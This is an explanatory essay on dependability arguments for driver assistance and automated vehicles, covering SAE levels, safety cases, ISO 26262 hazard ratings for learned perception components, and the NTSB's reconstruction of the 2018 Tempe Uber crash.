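# Driver assistance and automated vehicles as cognitive systems that need dependability arguments

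## Why cars are the usual example of a cognitive system, and what dependability means for them

A cognitive system is a technical system that perceives its surroundings, interprets them and chooses actions. Most such systems contain at least one learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Hospital software, farm machinery and warehouse robots can all be cognitive systems, but engineers who ask how to show that such a system deserves trust usually use the example of a car that drives itself or helps a human to drive.

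A car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a pedestrian who stands at the kerb 40 metres ahead, half hidden by a parked van. The car has to perceive the person, using a camera and a detector that marks part of the image as a human being. It has to interpret the scene by working out how far away the person is and which way they face. It then has to predict whether they will step out in the next second or two, decide whether to brake, and act by sending a command to the brakes. The car covers almost 14 metres a second and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. That leaves about 26 metres, or just under two seconds, for everything before the braking.

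Papers divide this chain differently. *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a white paper by Putzer and Wozniak from the Munich research institute fortiss, uses three functions. Perception, which includes prediction under the name "intent recognition", produces a model of the situation. Deliberation turns that model into a plan, and execution turns the plan into commands. *Closing the gaps*, by Burton and McDermid (2023), uses four steps, which are sense, understand, decide and act. In every version, each step works from the output of the one before, so if the detector misses the pedestrian, a planner that works flawlessly can still plan for an empty street.

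### From a five-ton van to "cognitive automobiles"

Cars became the usual example of a cognitive system over about forty years, largely in Germany. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at a newly founded university in Munich, began work on computer vision for vehicles in the 1970s. *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 2024) is his own account of the results. In 1987 his van VaMoRs drove itself along an empty stretch of new autobahn at 96 km/h, its top speed. After that demonstration, the European research programme PROMETHEUS accepted cameras for steering instead of electromagnetic fields from cables under the road. In 1994 two Mercedes saloons drove themselves in heavy three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h, changing lanes and tracking up to ten other vehicles. A year later one of Dickmanns's cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, processing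 a new image every 40 milliseconds.

For each object, the software stored a three-dimensional shape and equations describing its motion. It predicted where the object's features would appear in the next image and used the prediction error to correct the object's estimated position and speed. A cognitive system therefore does not need a neural network, and Putzer and Wozniak explicitly say that artificial intelligence is not required.

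The name dates from 2006, when a research centre called "Cognitive Automobiles" opened with partners in Karlsruhe and Munich. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it until 2010. *Cooperative Cognitive Automobiles* (2007), by Stiller, Färber and Kammel, describes driving as a "comprehensive example" of how intelligent beings perceive and interact with their environment. It also criticises the driver assistance of the day for failing to reliably recognise situations in which it was likely to perform badly. The paper proposes passing a measure of confidence along the whole processing chain, with each step adding its own uncertainty to what it receives. Trust was thus part of the programme from the start, and the DFG's project record, *TRR 28*, lists measures of trust in a chosen behaviour among the centre's aims.

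Stiller and colleagues wrote down how a car should choose under uncertainty. Let g stand for the evidence (pixels, features, rules, prior knowledge), s for the traffic situation and b for a possible behaviour, and let c(b, s) be the cost of doing b in situation s. The expected cost of b is then

k(b; g) = ∫ c(b, s) p(s | g) ds

and the car picks the behaviour with the lowest k. Some invented numbers show how this works for the pedestrian. Suppose braking costs 10 whatever happens, while carrying on costs nothing if the pedestrian stays put and 1,000 if they step out. If the probability of stepping out is 5%, carrying on has an expected cost of 50, and the car brakes. If it is 0.5%, the expected cost is 5, and the car carries on. The choice hangs on p(s | g), which Stiller and colleagues admit is difficult to formulate in general. An overconfident perception chain can spoil the decision although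 the decision rule is perfectly sound.

Later German work kept using cars as the example. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a white paper from fortiss and a Fraunhofer institute, uses automated emergency braking throughout. Burton and McDermid define their subject broadly enough to include medical devices and delivery drones, but take nearly all their examples from automated driving. *Cognitive Systems*, a web page about the services of Fraunhofer IESE, another Fraunhofer institute, calls automated driving a "prime example" of how hard it is to bring cognitive systems into real use.

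### What makes a car a hard case

The most common reason for using cars as the example in this literature is that streets are an open context. Rueß and Burton call a context open when nobody can specify the environment fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Some of the difficulties are physical, such as lens flare distorting a camera image or a manhole cover returning a false radar echo. Streets also change after the designers have finished. Rental scooters were almost unknown in 2016 but common in many cities by 2019, so street images collected in 2016 would show hardly any.

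No one can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. A programmer would need rules for a person pushing a bicycle, a child on an adult's shoulders, a worker halfway out of a manhole and a life-size photograph of a model on the side of a bus. This is a good reason to use a learned component, but a training set is only a sample of pedestrians, and the developers still have no definition to check the component against.

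The word "safe" causes similar difficulty. Rueß and Burton formalize it for emergency braking. If S is the set of known safe states, the braking function EB must satisfy EB(S) ⊆ S, so that braking from any state in S leads to a state in S. Somebody still has to identify S and decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace it to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from humans, who understood the context, to machines that do not.

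Short deadlines make all of these problems worse. Software that reads X-rays can usually take another minute, but a car keeps moving while its software computes. At 130 km/h, it travels 1.4 metres in the 40 milliseconds that Dickmanns's software had for each image.

Cars can also injure pedestrians, who have not read the manual or accepted its warnings as a buyer can. A manufacturer cannot deal with that risk through a contract with its customers, so the grounds for trusting the car must also convince people outside the company.

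Cars also have established safety standards that critics can use for comparison. The industry has had ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, since 2011, and has since added ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction and ISO/PAS 8800 for artificial intelligence. According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering assumes a responsible human as fallback, deterministic behaviour that makes tests meaningful, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before operation begins. Critics can identify where a learned component in a car breaks each of these assumptions, which is much harder in a field that never had such standards.

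A software fault is present in every car in a fleet that runs the same version, unlike a worn brake disc, which affects only one car. Duplicate computers inside each car do not help much if they run identical programs, because the programs share their design faults. However, one crash can reveal a fault in 100,000 cars, and one update can remove it from all of them or introduce a new one.

Cars are a biased example. A car can usually stop, and police and insurers count its worst failures, which are conspicuous. Advisory software in a clinic has no equivalent of stopping, and its errors may go unnoticed for years. Burton and McDermid intend their proposals for other open domains too, but expect people to adapt them, which seems suitably cautious.

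### The attributes of dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. It defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" is important because many drivers trust systems without good reason. A second definition provides the test, which is whether a system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Dependability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how the system is used. The concept covers five attributes.

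| Attribute | Definition | For a car |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The system is ready when the passenger wants to leave |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It drives the whole route without dropping out |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | It injures nobody |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Nobody has tampered with the software or the map |
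| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Engineers can correct the detector without spoiling what worked |

Avižienis and colleagues also separate faults, errors and failures. Suppose the training images showed hardly anyone under an umbrella. That fault stays dormant until a rainy day, when the detector misses a person and the car's model of the scene shows an empty kerb. The wrong model is the error. If the car then drives on without slowing, the service has failed. Many errors don't lead to a failure, for instance because the radar detects the person anyway. Under their definition, a service also fails when the system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification described the function badly, which matters a good deal for learned components.

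The attributes can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as one such pair. If dirt covers the main camera of a driverless taxi on a side street, the car can brake gently and wait at the kerb, which is safe enough. On a freeway, the same reaction would leave a stationary object in front of traffic moving at 110 km/h, so the car might do better to keep driving with its other sensors until it reaches a shoulder. *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, gives a similar example in which a freeway system that suffers a failure leaves the active lanes before it stops. Stopping reduces availability in both places because the passenger doesn't arrive, but on the freeway, designing the car to stop at every doubt may also make it less safe.

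### Who drives, and under what conditions

A car's fallback is what it does when normal driving cannot continue. The six SAE levels differ partly in who or what is responsible for the fallback.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
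| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, with no limits on conditions | System | System |

At SAE Levels 0 to 2, the car has a driver assistance system, and a human stays responsible for the driving. From Level 3 upwards, it has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while it is on. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so SAE classes it as Level 0, "no driving automation", even if it uses a sophisticated learned detector.

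A car's automation level specifies who must catch the system's mistakes, not how well the system drives. The manufacturer assigns the level from the design, and SAE International notes that nobody can derive it from observation. A Level 2 car that completes a hundred trips without help is still a Level 2 car, because its driver must still watch. The level therefore affects what evidence a dependability argument needs. At Level 2, the argument needs evidence about human attention. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to take over, so the argument needs evidence that a person who was doing something else can take over in time. From Level 4, the argument must also cover the fallback, because the system can no longer rely on a human for it.

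Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, which is the set of road, weather, traffic and speed conditions it is designed for. One of SAE's examples is a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 have to enforce these limits themselves, while at Levels 1 and 2 the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on.

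A narrow domain makes the open environment more manageable and is probably the most useful tool designers have, but it does not remove the problem of perception. SAE describes a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the system can follow the map and the car ahead, but if they stay faded, it prompts the user to take over. It relies on its own sensors and software to detect that the lines are gone.

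### Approval before the sale, or correction after it

Who examines a manufacturer's claims depends on where it sells the car. The European Union and many countries outside it require type approval. A new type of car can go on sale only after a public authority, usually with help from a testing organisation, has examined a representative vehicle and its documents and approved the type. The manufacturer must then build every car of that type to match.

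The United States relies on self-certification, which means the manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal safety standards without prior approval from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency tests some cars after they reach the market, collects complaints and investigates suspected defects. If it finds a safety defect, it can press for or order a recall, in which the manufacturer formally corrects the defect in vehicles already in use, often with a software update. Europe has recalls too, but the American system relies on them far more.

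Type approval lets an authority read the manufacturer's dependability argument and refuse the system before the first sale, whereas under self-certification the argument may stay inside the company until an investigator asks for it. Self-certification can bring a new system into real traffic sooner, where rare situations occur that no test included, but the people in that traffic bear the risk in the meantime. Learned components seem to need elements of both arrangements.

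### How a dependability argument works

A dependability argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. If its main claim is about safety, it is called a safety case. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case". In an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE recommend this approach for technologies too new for anyone to rely on experience.

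The best-known way of drawing such arguments is Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the symbols: rectangles for claims, parallelograms for strategies, circles for evidence and ovals for assumptions. In words, and with invented figures, a small argument about the pedestrian might look like this:

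- Claim: on dry city streets, by day and at up to 50 km/h, the car brakes in time for pedestrians who step onto the road.
  - Strategy: follow the chain from camera to brakes and show that each step does its part.
    - Sub-claim: the detector finds pedestrians early enough.
      - Evidence: results on 20,000 test scenes that the developers kept out of the training data.
      - Objection: only eleven of those scenes show a person in a wheelchair.
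    - Sub-claim: the planner orders full braking whenever a detected pedestrian steps out.
      - Evidence: simulation results.
    - Sub-claim: the brakes stop the car within 14 metres.
      - Evidence: measurements on a test track.
  - Assumption: the test scenes resemble the streets where people will use the car.

An assumption in this notation is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and it applies to everything beneath the point where it is attached. The argument here depends heavily on its assumption, because the 20,000 scenes are weak evidence about driving on the road if they do not resemble it.

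Version 3 of the standard added a way to draw objections. *Dialectic Extension*, a page in the manual of a software tool for the notation, describes two kinds of element, the counter goal (an opposing claim) and the counter solution (opposing evidence), and explains how to mark a challenged element as defeated. If the objection about wheelchairs stands, both the first sub-claim and the main claim lose their support. The manufacturer can then collect more scenes or narrow the claim further. It has already limited the claim to dry weather, but limiting it to streets without wheelchairs would hardly be practical.

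SCSC states that the diagram notation does not establish that an argument is true, and advises authors and reviewers to examine the structure critically to remove bias. Burton and McDermid add that an argument can become invalid as the system, its environment and society's expectations change. Adler and Kläs therefore suggest building parts of the argument into the software, so that the system can monitor key assumptions during operation and engineers can find weaknesses early.

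VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, publishes an application rule for this class of system, VDE-AR-E 2842-61. According to idw, a German science news service, fortiss led its development. The first part (VDE, 2021) sets out the general framework, with a reference life cycle modelled on IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for functional safety. The fifth part, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (VDE, 2025), covers development at the level of individual technologies.

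Putzer and Wozniak justify the rule by arguing that the older standards tacitly assume a closed environment, and that developers often build AI components in an ad hoc way that leaves too little material for a structured argument. They want to add an early phase in which developers work out how the system will share tasks with its user and interact with everything around it. They would also let each project select the aspects of trustworthiness it needs, such as safety, security, privacy or usability, and follow that selection through every later phase. The rule applies across industries, from medicine to aviation. Car manufacturers also have their own standards, and the oldest of those named here is ISO 26262.

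## Hands-off driving under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard

ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems from concept to disposal. A second edition replaced the 2011 original in 2018. Parts 3 and 6 matter most for a learned component. In Part 3, the concept phase, engineers work out what could go wrong and how rigorous the development has to be. Part 6 sets the corresponding requirements for software.

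Hands-off driving on motorways is a useful example for both parts. The system steers, accelerates and brakes on divided highways with clear lane markings, and the driver may let go of the wheel. It is still SAE Level 2, so the driver has to keep watching the road.

### From the item to its hazards

The work begins with the item definition. An item is a system or group of systems that provides a vehicle function. The definition describes what the item does, its boundary and what it exchanges with anything outside it. For hands-off driving, the item might include the camera, the radar, the map, the software that judges whether the road is suitable, the steering controller and the warnings to the driver. Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, compare a motorway assistant with a high-voltage battery and find the assistant far more complex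 because it has to coordinate with other vehicles, traffic signs and the rest of the car.

The hazard analysis comes next. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* by Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), a study for the American regulator NHTSA, gives a detailed public example. Lane centring is the steering half of hands-off driving. The team listed 24 functions of a generic system and used guide words to identify how each could go wrong. For example, the controller that calculates the steering correction could calculate too small a correction, calculate it only intermittently or steer in the wrong direction. All seven malfunctions they found for this function lead to a hazard. For another function, "determine roadway type", four of the six malfunctions are hazardous.

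A second method was to look for commands that are harmless in one context and unsafe in another, such as switching the system off while the driver is looking elsewhere. Together, the two methods identified five vehicle-level hazards, including steering too little, steering too much and a botched handover between system and driver.

### How severity, exposure and controllability give an ASIL

Engineers then combine each hazard with driving situations and rate every combination on three scales.

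| Class | Severity of the injuries | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

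Exposure describes how often a car is in the situation, regardless of how likely the malfunction is. A situation is E2 if most drivers meet it a few times a year, E3 if they meet it every month, and E4 if it occurs on almost every drive. Controllability describes whether the driver, or someone else at risk, can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

The three classes determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard prints a table of 36 combinations, but adding up the class numbers gives the same result:

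S + E + C = 7 → ASIL A; 8 → B; 9 → C; 10 → D

A sum of 6 or less gives QM (quality management), which means the normal quality process is enough and the standard requires no particular level of rigour. A zero on any scale also means no ASIL is needed. Half of the 36 combinations give QM, and only one gives ASIL D.

Suppose the lane centring suddenly steers the car towards the next lane at 120 km/h. The crash could kill someone (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If an attentive driver with both hands on the wheel can normally correct the car (C2), the three ratings add up to 9 and the hazard gets ASIL C. If the driver's hands are in their lap and their eyes are on a phone, C3 is more realistic, and the sum of 10 gives ASIL D.

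Becker and colleagues found the same sensitivity throughout their analysis. They rated two kinds of Level 2 system, one whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged and one whose design does not. The five hazards ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D for the first kind, but all five were ASIL D for the second, as they were for Levels 3 to 5. They made this distinction after reading reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems. They cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 700 milliseconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took around ten seconds to refocus on the road.

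Each hazard then leads to a safety goal, a requirement for the whole vehicle such as "the system shall not steer the car out of its lane". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, as do the requirements derived from the goal. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements in this way, along with 26 additional ones.

Engineers also have to name a safe state. At Level 2, according to Martin and colleagues, this is the state in which the driver has taken over full control. They divide the time between a fault and the harm it could cause into the time to detect the fault, the time to reach the safe state and any remaining margin. In an invented example, a car in the middle of its lane has 0.9 metres to the line on either side. If a fault turns it two degrees off course at 130 km/h, it drifts sideways at almost 1.3 metres a second and reaches the line after 0.7 seconds. If the driver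 needs 0.7 seconds to start steering, the system has no time to detect the fault or give a warning. When a car cannot reach its safe state soon enough, ISO 26262 requires an emergency operation, such as a backup controller holding the lane for a few more seconds.

### A QM rating and the hazard that remains

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a case in which this procedure probably gives false reassurance. A hands-off function relies on a learned perception component to judge, from camera, radar and satellite positioning, whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The car is on a road outside the domain that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The component places the car on the motorway, the system offers hands-off driving,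 and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and therefore give QM. They specify no safe state, and in place of a safety goal they note that the matter is not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the function only in a safe domain.

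The arithmetic is correct, but a single step up on any of the three scales would change the result from QM to ASIL A. S2 with C2 gives QM only at E1 or E2. Two of the three ratings are open to doubt.

The first is exposure. The situation in their table, "erroneous activation in roads close to highway", already includes the malfunction. Under the standard, exposure depends only on how often cars drive on such roads. Anyone whose commute follows a motorway drives on them every day, and if the average driver does so once a month, the class is E3.

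The other is controllability. C2 already gives the driver credit for being able to avoid harm, so citing the driver's responsibility as a further reason for QM counts the driver twice. A driver can also be responsible for avoiding harm without being able to do so. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves point out that drivers may not know which conditions the function needs. A driver who has just been offered hands-off driving has some reason to think the road is suitable.

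The ASIL D ratings in the NHTSA study concerned different hazards of a different system, so this result does not flatly contradict them. But both sets of ratings depend heavily on what the engineers assume about the driver. If those assumptions put a learned component under QM, it can escape most of the scrutiny the standard requires.

A higher ASIL would not have solved the whole problem, because the component's wiring and code had no faults and it behaved as it had been trained to. ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. This kind of weakness is a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed the same scenario under ISO 21448 and again rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. That standard calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever both ratings are above zero, whatever the exposure.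 The team assumed for the sake of argument that this risk was too high. Their example is constructed and not based on a crash or road test, so it shows that such a gap can exist but not how often it leads to harm.

To remedy this, they first require diverse sensing, then refine that requirement into measurable limits for the component. It must classify at least 99% of cases correctly by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with an alert to the driver and a controlled deceleration.

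The paper offers these figures as a proof of concept, and they are not very consistent with each other. Five scores a second make 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows only one. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one error in a thousand could lead to such an event. Someone would still have to show that drivers or other parts of the car catch the rest.

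### What the software part takes for granted

If the component does get an ASIL, its developers have to follow Part 6, which rests on the idea that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Part 6 sets no maximum error rate for software. The ASIL determines how much rigour is sufficient, and tables mark methods as recommended, highly recommended or neither for each ASIL.

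The methods depend on developers being able to trace every requirement down to the code. A reviewer can trace the confidence limit from the safety goal to a software requirement, and then to a few lines of code that compare the confidence score with 0.80 and trigger an alert. But the score comes from a neural network with perhaps millions of weights, and nobody can identify which of them implement "only on motorways".

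Part 6 also calls for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that have run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. Suppose a program allows hands-off driving if the driver asks for it, the car is on a motorway and the speed is below 130 km/h. Two tests cover both branches, but MC/DC needs four: one in which all three conditions hold and one in which each of them fails alone. In a neural network, the same multiplications and additions run for every image, so processing a single photograph can execute nearly all the code. Full coverage therefore gives almost no evidence of how the network will treat the next photograph.

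The third presupposition is a design that people can review. Part 6 calls for small components, clear names and no hidden data flow, so that colleagues can read the code and find mistakes that the tests missed.

### How much carries over to a learned component

Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada examined these conflicts in two studies. Both used the 2011 edition of the standard and the machine learning of the time, so their counts are out of date, but they still show with unusual precision where the methods stop working.

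Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found five areas where machine learning conflicts with the standard: the definition of hazards, the types of fault, the use of training data in place of a specification, the use of learning for a whole system, and the required software techniques. They recommended widening the definition of hazard to include harm from the interaction of driver and car when nothing malfunctions, which would have covered the Qualcomm case. They also counted 75 software techniques in the standard, of which 34 apply to single software units. They sorted those 34 by whether they work for a learned component as they stand, need adapting or do not apply. About 40% did not apply. For example, "No multiple use of variable names" has no meaning for a trained network. Fault injection can still be used, since testers can change weights at random and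 observe the effect.

*Automotive safety and machine learning* by Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) looked at the same techniques for ASIL D, where 27 of the 34 are highly recommended. Seven of these need adapting, including inspection, static code analysis and two coverage measures. In interviews, two safety experts suggested adapting them by putting requirements on the training process and the network's design, and by testing how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The paper is not quite consistent on coverage. Its table lists branch coverage as something current tools can handle, while the text calls it irrelevant whether a neural network has full branch coverage. Two interviews are also weak evidence for changing a standard.

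The longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), goes through Part 6 requirement by requirement. It counts 83 methods, probably because it includes eight coding guidelines that the earlier total left out. The table gives the results for the groups the paper assesses in detail.

| Methods in Part 6 | Assessment for a learned component |
|---|---|
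| Coding guidelines (8) | Mostly not applicable, though low complexity, clear diagrams and naming conventions can make a model easier to interpret |
| Error detection in the architecture (6) | Range checks and control-flow monitoring work as before; plausibility checks, data checks and external monitors work as far as a partial specification reaches; diverse design can use different models and training sets |
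| Error handling in the architecture (4) | Applicable, including graceful degradation and redundancy |
| Notations for unit design (4) | Applicable, but without common standards |
| Design principles for units (10) | Not applicable, because they assume conventional program code |
| Verification of units (8) | Walk-throughs and inspections need an interpretable model; formal and static methods were still research topics |
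| Unit testing (5) | Interface and resource tests apply directly; requirements-based tests reach as far as the partial specification; fault injection needs methods specific to the model; comparing a design model with its code does not apply |
| Deriving test cases (4) | Applicable, given a partial specification |
| Structural coverage (3) | Not directly applicable, but researchers had proposed substitutes, such as counting activated neurons |

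Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would survive under two handicaps. For an ASIL a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

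| Handicap | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but nobody can interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has both handicaps. They give no score for that combination, but it can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

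Under Part 6, every failure on a test case is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can remove an error once they know the input that triggers it. For hardware, a very low failure rate is acceptable because nobody can eliminate random failures. A learned component counts as software but is closer to hardware in this respect, since it normally keeps some errors on its test set however long it is trained. The requirement is therefore a problem for learned components even where the methods carry over.

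Salay and Czarnecki propose new requirements to fill the gaps. The first is that developers must program any safety requirement they can specify completely. They would program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would need learning, since pedestrians have no complete definition. For learned components, Salay and Czarnecki replace the full specification with the strongest partial one that developers can write, together with requirements for the data. A partial specification might state that a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall, or that moving a person slightly to the right in the image must not change the detector's output. Both are easy to check, but they leave most of the task unspecified, so a detector could satisfy them and still miss every person in a wheelchair.

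### Five principles and where each one falls short

The gaps are easier to see without the detail of 83 methods. Researchers in York condensed the common core of software safety standards into the "4+1" principles. There are four about the software and a fifth about how much confidence each of the four needs. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for what is still missing before autonomous AI-based systems can reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems, and they trace the gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument. The component that judges the domain for hands-off driving runs into difficulty with every one of the principles:

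1. Developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. Here the QM rating meant that no such requirement existed at first, and "recognise a suitable road" has no complete definition anyway.
2. The intent of these requirements survives as developers break them down into smaller ones. For a learned component, much of the intent ends up in the choice and labelling of training images, and no reviewer can confirm that half a million images mean the same as "only on motorways".
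3. The software satisfies the requirements. Test results give an error rate for the roads in the test set, which is weaker than a demonstration that the component meets the requirement on every road.
4. Developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself may introduce. A network might have learned to recognise motorways by their blue signs, which also stand on the roads leading to them. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to check why a test passed as well as whether it did.
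5. Confidence in all this is in proportion to the risk. An ASIL tells programmers which methods are enough, but Salay and Czarnecki found no settled set of good practices for machine learning that an ASIL could call on.

Burton and colleagues propose extensions to conventional assurance, but expect only that together these "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. The second and fourth principles seem the hardest to uphold, because better testing does not help much with either.

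### What the standard still governs

Safety engineers rightly point out that a learned component is only a small part of a car. ISO 26262 still applies to the steering motor, the power supply and the processor that runs the network. If a memory chip flips one bit of a weight, even a perfectly trained network can give a wrong answer, and that is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The standard sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. The standard also covers all the programmed software, including the code that turns a low confidence score into an alert.

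Most importantly, the standard applies to monitors, separate programs that check a learned component and overrule it if necessary. Salay and Czarnecki describe several designs, including a safety envelope, in which the learned component may choose only among actions that a programmed component has found safe. In another design, a monitor with a high ASIL switches the function off when the network's output violates the partial specification. The standard also lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, so they can assign all of an ASIL B requirement to a monitor and rate the learned component QM. This is a much better reason for a QM rating than the driver's responsibility, because the engineers have to show that the monitor works.

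Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attention has wrongly shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They think the dependability argument should rest mainly on the system around the learned component. This is convincing for many functions. For example, an ordinary program can limit how far and how fast a network turns the steering wheel, and Part 6 of the standard suits such a program very well.

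The approach works less well when the monitor would have to perceive the world itself. A programmed detector that treats every radar echo as a possible person does not need to recognise pedestrians, but it will also make the car brake for manhole covers, and sudden braking on a motorway is itself hazardous. For the hands-off function, a monitor could compare the car's satellite position with a map, but the limits that Abbaspour and colleagues propose allow a satellite error of up to 10 metres before the car has to recalibrate or switch to other sensors. If the parallel road is only 8 metres from the motorway, a monitor that relies on satellite positioning alone can make the same mistake as the component it checks.

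## The Tempe crash of 2018 and ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a fault

An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, although investigators found no malfunction in it. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV in which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed an automated driving system it was still developing. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system.

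The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its inspectors found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it is of little use in this case.

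### The last six seconds

The SUV carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, with speeds converted.

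| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
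| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; steering around it is no longer possible and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

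The sensors detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away. Her successive positions showed that she was moving steadily from left to right, but the software discarded an object's history whenever its classification changed. After each change, it treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along a lane. It did not predict that she would cross the road until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

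The software also was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB at one point attributes the misclassification to the missing crosswalk, but elsewhere describes classifying an object and assigning it a goal as separate steps. If they were separate, the missing crosswalk explains the wrong prediction but not the wrong classification.

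Uber had added the one-second pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alert sounded. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact.

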